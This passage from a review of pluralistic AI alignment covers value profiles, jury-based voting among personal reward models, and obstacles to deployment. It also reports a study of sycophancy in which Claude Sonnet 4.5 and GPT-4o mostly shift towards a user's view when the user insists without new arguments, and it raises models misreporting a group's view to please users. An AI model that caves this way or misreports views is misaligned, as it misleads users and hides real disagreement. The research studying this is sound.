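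Kim and colleagues also built value profiles for 22 American demographic groups from 5% of a survey's data, and used them to predict each group's most common answers to the survey. Compared with only naming the group, using the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. The largest gain was for religious groups with Phi-4 (from 44.5% to 57.4%), but Phi-4 did slightly worse with profiles for regional groups.

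### A jury that votes on replies

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) keeps people's preferences separate until the system makes a decision. The system first learns a few shared scoring functions V, called reward bases, from many people's comparisons. Each person n then needs only a short list of weights wₙ to define their personal reward model, Rₙ = wₙV. To answer a question, the language model generates several candidate replies, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

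The jurors vote on replies, which avoids the problem of separate averages. A jury of Carla, David and Eva would reject the passport check. But as with any majority vote on conclusions, there may be no consistent set of reasons to publish with the decision.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, setting their typical weights on six moral foundations by hand. Each jury had 30 members, and the table shows which reply won most often in 200 random draws. The last two columns are for juries drawn equally from all three centuries. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first-place rankings, and Copeland's method picks the reply that wins the most pairwise majority votes.

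| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | Mixed jury: plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury: Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender equality | reply 6 | reply 8 | reply 6 | reply 8 |
| marriage | reply 4 | reply 6 | reply 4 | reply 6 |
| witchcraft | reply 3 | reply 3 | reply 3 | reply 3 |

On two of three questions, the voting rule decided whether the mixed jury gave the 16th-century answer or the 20th-century one. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other most, which probably helped their answer under rules that depend on first-place rankings. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. The choice of rule matters most where people disagree most. In those cases, RLHF applies the Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

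Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding a near-copy of a reply does not change the result. Language models often produce several similar replies, which could otherwise split the votes of like-minded jurors.

The jury can also change with the society. Developers ask new people a small set of questions and fit their weights, without retraining the reward bases. If the jury contains everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by at most δ per round, then the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most

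estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

With ω = 5, the last term is 2δ. A shorter window makes the jury more current but smaller, which increases the sampling error. The bound assumes that the fixed reward bases can still express what people care about. If a new concern arises that the bases do not capture, changing their weights will not help.

### Should a model show the disagreement?

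Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to seeking pluralism through aggregation because they hold that pluralism requires visible disagreement within a conversation. Models trained with RLHF tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so a model may express many views across all its conversations while each user hears only their own view repeated. Vishwarupe and colleagues also hold that a model should change its position in response to reasons, not pressure.

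The test uses 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contestable claim, gets the model's reply, and then insists on the claim without offering a new argument. Independent coders scored the model's second reply between 0 and 1. To score high, the reply must acknowledge the limits of the model's perspective, identify the conflict between views, and either maintain the model's position or revise it for a good reason.

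| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of revisions made for good reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The coders counted ambiguous revisions as giving in, so the true share of well-founded revisions may be higher, although the paper calls these figures upper bounds. Every conversation put the model under pressure, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. But the central point does not depend on the exact numbers. A model can start with a representative set of answers and still abandon each one when a user complains.

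The objection applies most strongly to methods that produce a single consensus. A model that told the three residents only that the country should introduce the passport check would hide that two of them disagree. Methods that keep several agreements can avoid this. For example, a model advising the Dutch municipality could present the eight groups' energy priorities, with each group's size and reasons, and then state which policy a chosen aggregation rule supports. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several viewpoints, so a separate model for each group may not be necessary.

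Even with several agreements, keeping a model from giving in to pressure requires training or checks on whole conversations. A published record of the agreements would help with these checks, because a reviewer could see whether the model had misreported a group's view to please the user. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that aggregation is still necessary, and they raise the same question about their own scores, since somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason.

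### From survey data to models in use

Lera-Leri et al. and Hernández-Sánchez et al. computed their agreements from survey data and did not use them to train or steer a language model. Huang et al. trained a model on statements that people had voted for, not on value systems, and Freedman's jurors were simulated. Kim et al. come closest to combining value systems and steering a model with the result. They merge the values expressed in many answers into a group profile that steers a model, but they used it to predict survey answers rather than to decide how a chatbot should treat the public.

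The number of options is one obstacle to going further. The Dutch value-option matrix has only 30 cells, and people's written reasons could fill them. A chatbot's possible replies are unlimited, so a program has to judge how far each new reply serves each value. Language models can do this quickly, but their judgements often conflict. Reward bases can also score new replies, but it may be impossible to say what a learned basis represents, which makes the result harder to explain to the people it affects.

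Checking for soundness also takes work. The 275 statements in the public constitution experiment form 37,675 pairs, and two principles may conflict only in situations nobody thought of. A jury avoids this check but needs several candidate replies and a vote for every question.

Representing many people is harder than computing with their values. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate one person's weights. But a panel of 1,002 Americans cannot represent users in other countries, and a worldwide panel would require choosing whether to count people or countries equally, a choice that decided the order of religiosity and permissiveness in the European data. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that collective methods can fall short of democratic legitimacy even when they move beyond the developers' own values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals,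 Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly treats alignment as a matter of governance, because institutions have to settle whose interests count and let affected people contest the answer. Publishing the values, weights and aggregation rules would give those people something specific to contest, provided that the developer has to respond.
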